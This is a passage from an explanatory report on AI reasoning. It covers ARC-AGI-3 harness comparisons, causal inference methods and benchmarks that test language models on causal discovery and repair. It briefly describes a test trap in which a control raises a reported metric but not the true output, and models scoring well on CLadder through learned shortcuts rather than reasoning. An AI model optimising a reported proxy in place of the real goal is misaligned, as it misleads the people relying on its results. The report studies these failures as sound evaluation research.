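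ARC Prize also saw Opus 4.7 settle too quickly on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to another without acting on it. OpenAI later offered a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour, saying that the model couldn't see its own earlier reasoning.

### Two harnesses for the same model

Modern language models write out private reasoning before they reply, and the harness determines whether it is kept. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that ARC Prize's official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief comments in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

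The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold no more than 42 frames. Some levels take people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the first frames of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compacted messages instead of dropping them, as it does in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported that OpenAI compared this score favourably with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's figure came from the harder private games and the official harness, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better. Chollet accepted that companies might use different settings, provided they reported the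 settings and the costs.

Since September, ARC Prize has published two results for each model that can run with both its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model can keep only what it writes in its visible notes. In the prompt, ARC Prize now invites the model to write such notes, a change it had made when it tested Opus 4.8. The Provider Adapter uses the context management that the model's maker designed, which for OpenAI means the two settings from its July test.

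The table shows the main results on the private games. They come from ARC Prize's pages and from Faisal, except for the estimate for Sol. OpenAI gave that estimate at Astra's launch, according to intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
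| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objected that widely repeated comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. The objection is right, but the title overstates the harness's effect. From Sol to Astra, the score rose by 55 points in the Standard harness and by about 70 with the adapter, so the new model accounts for most of the 92-point gap either way.

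The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike harnesses built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that one such harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. *VISTA* (2026) describes a visual harness with which Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games in 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of general intelligence, because harness designers can study those games. To make the point, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

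### What the gap says about memory

The difference between the two columns is mostly due to short-term memory. Astra could already work out the rules of a new game, but in the Standard harness it kept losing its earlier reasoning. It had a record of the actions it had taken but not of what it had been trying to learn from them.

More thinking on each turn didn't make up for the lack of the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort. At "none" there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping the history in a better form. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it didn't have to rediscover so much.

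ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to manage with visible notes alone. Human testers didn't face this limit, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. But the harness does usefully measure how well a model chooses what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 did this better than GPT-6.2 Astra, scoring 11 points higher, although Astra scored slightly higher with the adapter.

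Neither harness tests long-term memory, because the model only has to remember what happened earlier in the same game and carries no memory into the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) let a model return to the same games with its notes, which saved it effort on those games but not on new ones. This fits the mixed results on repeated play in Epoch AI's board game.

### Models with public weights

Models whose weights anyone can download did far worse on the games. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 5.81% for the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek's model did well on the older puzzles, scoring 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only a little higher there, at 83.9%, but reached 72.4% on the games. A model that can infer a rule from finished examples evidently can't always find one by experiment. However, the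 list doesn't show which harness produced each score, and DeepSeek's model may have played without an adapter's help.

The competition suggests that the right software can make up much of the difference. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. To run the model on a single graphics card, the system removed some of the network's specialised parts and stored others with only three bits per weight. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won that track with 72.56% on the private games.

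Frieder's agent learns a game without changing its weights. It tests an idea about the rules with a short series of actions and records the result in files that remain available when its context window fills up. The files list the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse. The list of failed ideas should stop the agent from wasting moves on the same wrong theory twice. For the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. That system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

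The paper's title refers to its conclusion that no single component explains the scores. Some components had nothing to do with reasoning. For example, faster text generation mattered because the whole run had to finish in nine hours. One of the selected entries also switched after six hours to weights that Frieder had improved by reinforcement learning.

These entries are good evidence that notes and experiments can make an open model much more capable, but weaker evidence of the model's own generality, because a person who knew the games' format designed the procedure. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper excludes such systems from the official leaderboard for this reason.

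### Astra's symbolic notes

GPT-6 Astra came up with a similar procedure for itself. In one game, it wrote notes such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded the current level, 8, and the direction a central part had turned. It wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which meant changing the colour 8 mechanism and then the colour 10 mechanism. Other notes listed each control's coordinates so that Astra could turn the plan into clicks. In a different game, it recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction the player was facing, and whether the player was carrying anything.

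ARC Prize had seen other models write notes, but none as precise or compact as Astra's. Such notes are useful because they leave out nearly all of a frame's 4,096 cells and keep the few facts that determine what will happen next. Astra could then try out a sequence of moves in its notes before making any of them. LeCun wanted a world model to make this possible, and Opus 4.7 failed to do it with the container and the paint. Some theorists have tried to prove that every capable general agent needs a model of its world, though people wouldn't have to be able to read it.

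When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness in which it could run code, Astra wrote four programs for a maze game with guards. The first found routes, and the next two handled fighting and predicted patrols. The fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened, which would have exposed the kind of false theory that let Opus 4.7 win a level by accident.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even once the models could win. Instead, leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's mechanics, and otherwise make almost no progress.

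### "Welcome to the AGI era"

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Constantin wrote that the claim rested on the 99.9% score. Fortune (2026) instead connected the claim to Astra's ability to operate a computer as people do, which Brockman had been thinking about since 2015. That ability would be stronger evidence of AGI under the economic definition than success at puzzle games, since so many jobs involve using a computer.

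ARC Prize called the result a step change but denied that it proved general intelligence, even though the foundation defines AGI by learning efficiency and Astra had just beaten people on its measure of learning efficiency. ARC Prize had already said at the launch in March that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. Chollet argued then that a true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, but that doesn't mean any system that solves them is an AGI.

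Chollet's formula gives another reason for caution. The scores count only the moves that Astra made while playing, not its training, which gave it far more text and practice than any person could get in a lifetime. The scores alone don't show whether OpenAI trained it on many similar games. If it did, some of Astra's efficiency came from that practice, and the result is much less impressive than it would be otherwise.

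In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by the notes. He has argued for nearly a decade, often against hostile opposition, that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he called it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build them. He mainly doubted Astra's robustness, suspecting that it would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that outsiders knew too little about how the system worked to predict where it would fail.

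The difference between the two harnesses gives Marcus's doubt some support. The same model lost more than a third of its score on the same games when it had to manage its own notes. But the private games were built to be unlike one another, and Astra won nearly all of them once it could remember its reasoning, which shows some robustness, though only within one format.

### What the games leave out

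Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people a few minutes, and every one has a fixed way to win, but real work often requires deciding whether a goal is worth pursuing or inventing something nobody has specified. ARC Prize is developing a fourth version, planned for early 2027, which Faisal says will concentrate on creating new ideas. The games also exclude language and cultural knowledge by design. Because they are turn-based, they can't test whether a system could react in time to a machine about to jam.

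The games are also unusually easy to experiment in. Each game is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The player chooses every action and can often undo a move. The technician had none of these advantages when she read her summer log, so she couldn't tell from the log alone whether a fan would stop the jams.

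## Causal questions put to statistical methods and language models

Statistical methods can answer some causal questions, such as whether a fan would stop the technician's jams, if someone knows or assumes enough about how the system works. Language models can answer many of these questions from general knowledge, which makes it hard to tell whether they could work out a cause that nobody had written about. As of late 2026, the best models can find the causes in small artificial systems by experiment, but they almost always fail to repair a fault that has two causes at once.

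### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining.

The first level is association, which covers questions such as how often the line jams on days when the motor runs hot. Statisticians write this as P(jam | hot), the probability of a jam given that the motor is hot, and they can estimate it from a log alone.

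The second level is intervention. If a fan kept the motor cool, how often would the line jam? Pearl writes this as P(jam | do(cool)). The "do" means someone has made the motor cool regardless of how fast the line is running, so a cool motor is no longer a sign of a slow line. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares this to a randomised controlled trial, which assigns treatment at random.

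The third level is the counterfactual, which asks what would have happened in a particular case. For example, the line jammed on 14 July with the motor hot, and we might ask whether it would have jammed that day if the motor had been cool. Nobody can rerun 14 July, so the answer has to come from a structural causal model, a set of equations for calculating each variable from its causes and from background conditions. Someone with such a model could work out the background conditions from what happened that day, change the temperature, and recalculate the rest.

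*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the answers at a higher level determine those at the levels below it, but not the other way round.

### Which kidney stone treatment works better?

In 1986, British doctors published results for 700 kidney stone patients. Half had open surgery and half had a less invasive procedure.

| | Treatment A succeeded | Treatment B succeeded |
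|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large kidney stones, but B did better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because doctors gave A mainly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Stone size was a confounder because it affected both the choice of treatment and the result.

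To estimate how well a treatment would work if every patient received it, a statistician can take its success rate for each stone size and weight it by how common that size is among all patients:

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{A})) = \sum_z P(\text{success} \mid \text{A}, z)\,P(z).$$

Here $z$ is the stone size. Small stones made up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%, so the estimates are

$$\text{A: } 0.931 \times 0.51 + 0.730 \times 0.49 \approx 83\%,$$

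$$\text{B: } 0.867 \times 0.51 + 0.688 \times 0.49 \approx 78\%.$$

This is called backdoor adjustment, and here it reverses the overall comparison. The raw figure for A was too low because 75% of A's patients had large stones, compared with 49% of all patients.

The adjusted figures are correct only if nothing besides stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. If doctors also preferred A for frailer patients, for example, 83% would probably still be too low. The method also requires that some patients with each stone size received each treatment, because weighting cannot replace a missing success rate.

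Whether to adjust for stone size depends on what causes what, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the same numbers came from a randomised trial of two drugs, and doctors measured the stones after a month of treatment. A drug might then succeed by shrinking the stones, and adjusting for their size would hide part of its benefit. The raw figures would be the right ones to use, and B would be the better choice.

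Even a perfect trial leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose treatment A would cure 83 of every 100 patients and treatment B would cure 78. Of the 22 patients B would not cure, A might cure only 5, if it cures everyone B cures and 5 others. A might also cure all 22, if B would cure all 17 patients whom A would not. A trial that gives each patient one treatment can't distinguish these possibilities.

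### Why a longer log doesn't help

Suppose the technician's log covers 100 days. The motor ran hot on 50 of them, and the line jammed on 40 of those. The motor ran cool on the other 50, and the line jammed on 10 of those.

These records could come from a factory where heat causes the extra jams. A fan would then reduce the number of days with jams from 50 to about 20. They could equally come from a factory where running the line fast causes both the heat and the jams, in which case a fan wouldn't reduce the jams. If nobody recorded the speed, both factories would produce the same log, and even a thousand more days of records wouldn't show which factory they came from.

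The causal hierarchy theorem, from Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, generalizes this point. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains that, by this theorem, purely observational data can't uniquely determine the answers to causal questions without causal assumptions. A method can therefore learn about causes from a log only if it adds assumptions to the data.

### Searching for the causal graph

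Adjustment starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. When nobody knows the graph, a causal discovery program can search for it. One of the best-known methods is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

Suppose the factory records line speed, motor heat, wear on the guide rail, and jams. In reality, speed causes heat and jams, and wear also causes jams. The algorithm begins by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any two that are independent, either overall or among days with the same values of other variables. Wear is independent of speed and heat, so the algorithm removes those two links. Heat and jams are correlated, but not among days with the same speed, so it removes that link too. This leaves heat linked to speed, speed to jams, and jams to wear.

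The algorithm next looks for a collider, a variable that two others cause. Speed and wear are independent, but both are linked to jams. If jams caused either of them, speed and wear would be correlated, so both arrows must point towards jams. The algorithm then adds an arrow to any remaining link where the opposite direction would create a cycle or another collider.

In this example, the algorithm can't determine whether speed causes heat or heat causes speed, because the data would look the same either way. Heat might cause speed if, for example, operators sped up the line whenever the motor felt warm. A fan would then slow the line and so prevent some jams. Someone who knows that operators set the speed according to the orders can rule this out, but the algorithm can't.

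The PC algorithm depends on several assumptions:

- Causes don't run in a circle.
- Once a variable's direct causes are fixed, it is independent of everything except its own effects. This is the causal Markov condition.
- Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from a coincidence, which researchers call faithfulness. It would fail if operators oiled the machine more at high speed and the oil exactly cancelled the extra jams.
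- The data include every common cause of the recorded variables. If the factory didn't record speed, the algorithm would keep a link between heat and jams.

It also needs enough data to tell which variables are independent. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, tested it on systems of four to seven variables with only 15 to 50 observations each. On average, 83% of the arrows it drew were correct, but it found only 10% of the true ones. They then added experiments chosen by a simple rule, changing the variable with the most undirected links and observing which of its neighbours responded. With these experiments, it found 33% of the true arrows, and 67% of the arrows it drew were correct.

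Deb and colleagues combine the two percentages in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. The PC algorithm with experiments scored 42.7%. With the same data and number of experiments available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Random graphs scored 23.6%. Sonnet did slightly better without experiments, at 36.1%. Both models are from early 2026, and some newer ones are much better at experimenting.

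These statistical methods are narrow. A person has to choose the variables, collect the data and judge whether the assumptions hold, and that judgement usually depends on the kind of general knowledge that language models have.

### The "causal parrots" dispute

A language model learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote. Unlike the technician's log, this text often includes statements about what causes what, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not by itself show that the model can't answer causal questions.

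Zečević and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. A researcher could collect measurements from many cities and mountains and infer that higher altitude makes the air colder. A language model can read the same conclusion on Wikipedia. They call this a "loop hole" in the theorem, because the training data contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires.

In 2023, researchers disagreed about how useful this was. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues studied models' knowledge of real-world causes and suggested starting causal analyses from it. For example, an analyst might learn from a model that doctors probably consider stone size when choosing a treatment, which is the assumption that justifies adjusting for it. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) thought that models could answer from existing causal knowledge, as a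 group of experts would, but couldn't yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily.

Zečević and colleagues made the stronger conjecture that a model that answers a causal question correctly does so only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. They called such models "causal parrots".

Their own experiments gave mixed results. One set of questions had the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. However, an earlier version of the paper was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so some questions may have been in its training data. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Its training data can't have included what a Quab causes, but it surely included many arguments of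 the same form.

Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that proving the conjecture is hardly feasible, since that would require finding the relevant facts in the training data. A more practical test is to give models causal problems with unfamiliar variables, so that they can't rely on remembered facts.

### Corr2Cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a test, called Corr2Cause. Each question lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables, with names such as A and B, and asks whether a causal claim follows. A claim follows only if it is true in every causal graph that fits the list. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, and there are no hidden variables, then A directly causes C. This is the reasoning used to identify speed and wear as causes of jams.

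About 85% of the claims in the test are invalid, so a model that always answered "no" would be about 85% accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore score models by F1 on the valid claims, which would be zero for that model. GPT-4 scored 29.1%, compared with 20.4% for random guessing. The best of 17 models, a small one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.4%.

After fine-tuning on examples, one small model scored 94.7%, but its score fell to 55.5% when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims and to 67.9% when they renamed the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet. The model had evidently learned much more about the wording of the questions than about causation.

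Two years later, reasoning models did far better without fine-tuning. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) put the steps of the PC algorithm in the prompt, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3%. When they gave it each step in a separate prompt, it scored 83.8%. GPT-4 had received no such instructions in the original test, so the improvement can't all be due to better models. o3-mini could follow a known procedure fairly well, but people had chosen the procedure and supplied the list of independent variables.

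### CLadder and its shortcuts

In the same year, Jin and a different group of colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities, and asks something like whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the language model is meant to extract the causal concepts from the description and then use causal inference to calculate the answer.

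Early models scored slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on CLadder, while current reasoning models regularly score over 90%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this improvement probably reflects shortcuts that models learned from CLadder questions, which are now widely available online.

Many of the questions about interventions have such a shortcut. A model can compare the first two probabilities in the question, check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", and ignore the causal graph. This gives the right answer nearly every time. Comparing the raw success rates this way in the kidney stone data would favor the wrong treatment, so a test on which the shortcut works so well can't show whether a model understands confounding.

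To find out how well shortcuts could work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions. It answered 87% correctly. Four small language models, which had scored between 52% and 64%, all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples.

They also removed information from the questions. Five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points of accuracy when the questions omitted the causal graph and background conditions. When the questions omitted some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard-working" became "working".

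This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models were using shortcuts specific to CLadder. Some questions are about familiar things, so a model that can't calculate an answer could still make a reasonable guess from general knowledge. It might also infer a missing graph from the probabilities that remain.

Clarke and colleagues' last test is harder to interpret. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract variable names, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%, so CounterBench seems to have superficial patterns too. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test in 2025, so arithmetic is unlikely to be what limits its successors. They may lack the causal reasoning that CounterBench requires or interpret its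 questions differently from its designers.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Both benchmarks supply the evidence in the question, whereas the technician had to collect hers by experiment. A model that can run experiments is no longer limited to observation, so the theorem isn't an obstacle. It is not yet known whether a model could learn how to experiment by reading about it.

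Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system can learn how to discover and use causal relationships from passive data. They compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments. Their agent learned by imitating recordings of an expert and did no experiments of its own during training. In each recording, the expert first changed every variable in a small system to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

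The systems had five variables, A to E. In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. An agent that could only repeat causal facts from its training would have ignored D, but this agent experimented, found the new connection and used it. Its rewards were close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simple rules based on correlation.

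A second experiment had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment only on those, even in combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. It could apply an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt contained examples of experiments with explanations.

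The parrot argument is therefore only partly right. A model can't learn what causes the jams on one particular machine from reading alone, but text also describes how people find causes, and a model can apply that method to a machine nobody has written about. Some theorists go further and argue that an agent able to cope with enough different changes must have learned a causal model.

However, the experimental conditions favoured this kind of learning. The agent had an unlimited supply of recordings from an expert who made no mistakes, whereas real text includes badly designed studies and often leaves out failed attempts. Chinchilla also needed examples of what to do, so a harder test is whether a model will design a suitable experiment without them.

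### Finding causes with random names

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with 13 models. The variables have random strings for names, so general knowledge doesn't help. The agent has a budget for observations and experiments, and experiments use more of it. It has to identify every direct cause of an outcome and estimate the size of each effect. The systems it studies are noisy, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it also has to decide how many cases to test.

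Finding direct causes by experiment requires holding other variables fixed. Suppose running the line one step faster causes 2 extra jams directly and also heats the motor by 3 degrees, with each degree causing 1 more jam. An agent that raises the speed one step and lets the motor heat up will see 5 extra jams. If it keeps the temperature constant, it will see only the 2 that speed causes directly. Without that control, it can also mistake an indirect cause for a direct one.

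In one group of tests, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of causes every time. Two other models, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, succeeded 60% and 53% of the time. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In a separate comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was built for speed, reached 93% and beat every larger "pro" model.

A model can't recite the causes of a variable whose name is a random string, so Astra's result is good evidence against the conjecture that models only repeat causal facts. It doesn't prove that reading alone was enough, because current models may have learned to experiment during reinforcement learning, which often includes acting and seeing the results.

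Liu and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the most detail. It identified the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when they gave it results from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments were uncontrolled. It was also poor at designing experiments itself. Even when they showed it the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect, it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

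They attribute 94% of the errors in systems with linear effects to experimental design. But that figure depends on treating only experiments as evidence, and most of the errors were Sonnet 4.6's. Because the agent can observe every variable in these systems, it can also find the direct causes by statistically adjusting ordinary observations. A short program that did this succeeded in 98.7% of trials with a fifth of the standard budget, while six language models together succeeded in 16 of 48.

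Liu and colleagues then credited the agents with any correct adjustment they could have made from data they already had. The share of errors due to experimental design fell from 94% to 31%, and most of the rest were now counted as failures to use the available evidence. The weaker models apparently neglected standard statistics as much as they neglected good experiments.

Three models that had never run controlled experiments ran about three to five per task when given a written five-step procedure. They then found the right causes 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. A model that needs such a procedure can still be useful, but only if someone knows which procedure suits the problem.

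### Repairing a system that has gone wrong

ACED-Repair is closer to the technician's task. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) introduced it along with one other test. The agent manages a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. It can adjust about 25 controls and run up to 15 experiments to find a repair.

Each system contains a trap. In some, an unrecorded common cause makes a variable look harmful when it isn't. In others, one control improves the reported output but not the true output, which the agent never sees. To pass, the agent has to recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause well enough.

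GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with public weights each passed in less than 4%. The table shows how often some of the models reached each stage in their first run.

| Model | Tested a useful control by itself | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
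| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 4% | 6% | 2% |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always tested something useful, but in half the cases they never found the right setting or combination. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test anything useful, and even when it found a working repair, it usually couldn't explain the repair.

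The models did much better when they were given the questions to ask. In the companion test, ACED-Query, agents answer questions such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on the simplest set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on this test, although it repaired almost nothing in the other one.

Memory was part of the difficulty, though not for every model. By default, the agent sees only its latest result and its notes from the previous turn, though it can run code on the stored data. When shown the full history, Astra passed in 56% of cases instead of 41%, but GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve.

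A simple program also repaired nearly as many systems as the best agent, Astra. The program repaired 51% and Astra 53%, counting cases where Astra's explanation was wrong. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. It couldn't explain the cause well, but correlation was evidently a good enough guide to what to test, so a successful repair isn't by itself evidence of causal understanding.

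Chen and colleagues deliberately made general knowledge unreliable by giving the controls realistic names but random effects, so knowing how a real greenhouse works could mislead the agent. In a real factory, such knowledge would usually narrow the search. But few factories would let an agent change any control it chose 15 times, with a fresh batch of 400 units each time.

The clearest weakness was with faults with two independent causes, of which no model repaired more than 6%. The agents rarely recommended repairs for both causes. If a loose guide rail and a high line speed were both causing jams, tightening the rail would stop only some of the jams. The technician would have to notice that the improvement was too small and keep looking.

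## Proofs that a capable general agent must have a model of its world

The bottling technician can often predict what a change to the line would do. Most lists of prerequisites include an ability like this, but the case for including it rests mainly on analogy with people. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must have a model of its world, regardless of its design or training. One proof is about agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the other is about agents that achieve goals with many steps. Both assume that the agent performs very well, and the model they guarantee can fall well short of an understanding of how the world works.

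In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent agent needs no model of the world, because the world is its own best model and the agent could simply react to what it perceived. Gato later seemed to support this view by learning hundreds of tasks without a separate part for predicting the effects of its actions. Those who disagree often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller always does the same thing in the same state. Such a controller might even do the same thing in every state.

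### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt's proof is about an agent that makes a single decision and receives a payoff. Suppose a program decides each morning whether to keep the technician on standby. Standby saves $600 if the motor runs hot that day and wastes $400 if it runs cool. The decision doesn't affect the motor, which fits the proof's simplifying assumption that the agent's decision never changes the conditions that determine its payoff.

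The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible average payoff and its own:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff of the best policy}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff of the agent's policy}].$$

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the best policy would save $300 a day on average and the program saves $280, the program's regret is $20 a day.

The agent also has to do well after interventions on its environment, such as fixing the speed of the line, raising every temperature by 5 degrees, or choosing between such changes at random. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment, and who can't make random decisions there to see what happens.

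They prove that if an agent has zero regret after every change of this kind, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects the payoff, including the probabilities. This is true of almost all environments, and the exceptions depend on exact coincidences. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction may leave out weak causes, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can use it to find decisions with low regret.

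### Reading a cause from an agent's choices

To see how the proof works, suppose an observer knows the payoffs but not whether the line's speed affects the motor's heat. In fact, the motor runs hot on 20% of days when managers set the line to slow and 80% of days when they set it to fast. On a slow day, standby is worth 0.2 × $600 − 0.8 × $400 = −$200 on average, so a good agent leaves the technician at home. From that choice alone, the observer can infer only that the chance of a hot motor on a slow day is below 40%, the break-even point for standby.

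The observer can find the exact figure by offering the agent a lottery. With probability $q$, the managers set the line to slow. Otherwise they heat the motor deliberately, which makes standby worth $600. The two choices are equally good when

$$-200q + 600(1-q) = 0,$$

which gives $q = 0.75$. An agent with no regret therefore keeps the technician on standby when $q$ is below 0.75 and leaves her at home when it is above. The observer finds this switching point by trying different lotteries and then works backwards. A switch at 0.75 means that standby is worth −$200 on slow days, so the motor must run hot on 20% of them.

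On fast days, standby is worth $400. The observer mixes these days with days when the managers cool the motor, which makes standby worth −$400, and finds that the agent switches at $q = 0.5$. The observer can then calculate that the motor runs hot on 80% of fast days. Setting the speed raises the chance of a hot motor from 20% to 80%, so speed causes heat. If speed had no effect on heat, and operators only ran the line faster when the motor felt warm, the two percentages would be equal. To test whether heat also affects speed, the observer would need a payoff that also depended on speed.

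The observer never measured speed or heat, and the agent didn't need to see either. Richens and Everitt tested how the method's accuracy depended on the agent's regret in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

The theorem also implies that if a log doesn't show whether speed causes heat or heat causes speed, training on that log alone can't guarantee an agent that decides well after every change to speed or heat.

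A sceptic could object that the proof assumes most of its conclusion, because an agent that always responds correctly to interventions knows their effects almost by definition. The objection is partly fair, since Richens and Everitt show that low regret and a good causal model are equivalent. But the equivalence isn't obvious beforehand, because the agent only has to make one decision well, and doing so requires information about how hidden variables affect one another.

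### Achieving goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed transition probability. The paper defines a world model as any reasonably accurate approximation of these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

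Goals can have several steps and offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The failure rate, $\delta$, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% achieves it at least 54% of the time.

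An observer can again recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose restarting a jammed line clears the jam 30% of the time. The observer asks the agent to restart a jammed line on ten occasions. Before starting, the agent can either press a green button, and succeed if at most $r$ restarts work, or press a blue button, and succeed if more than $r$ work.

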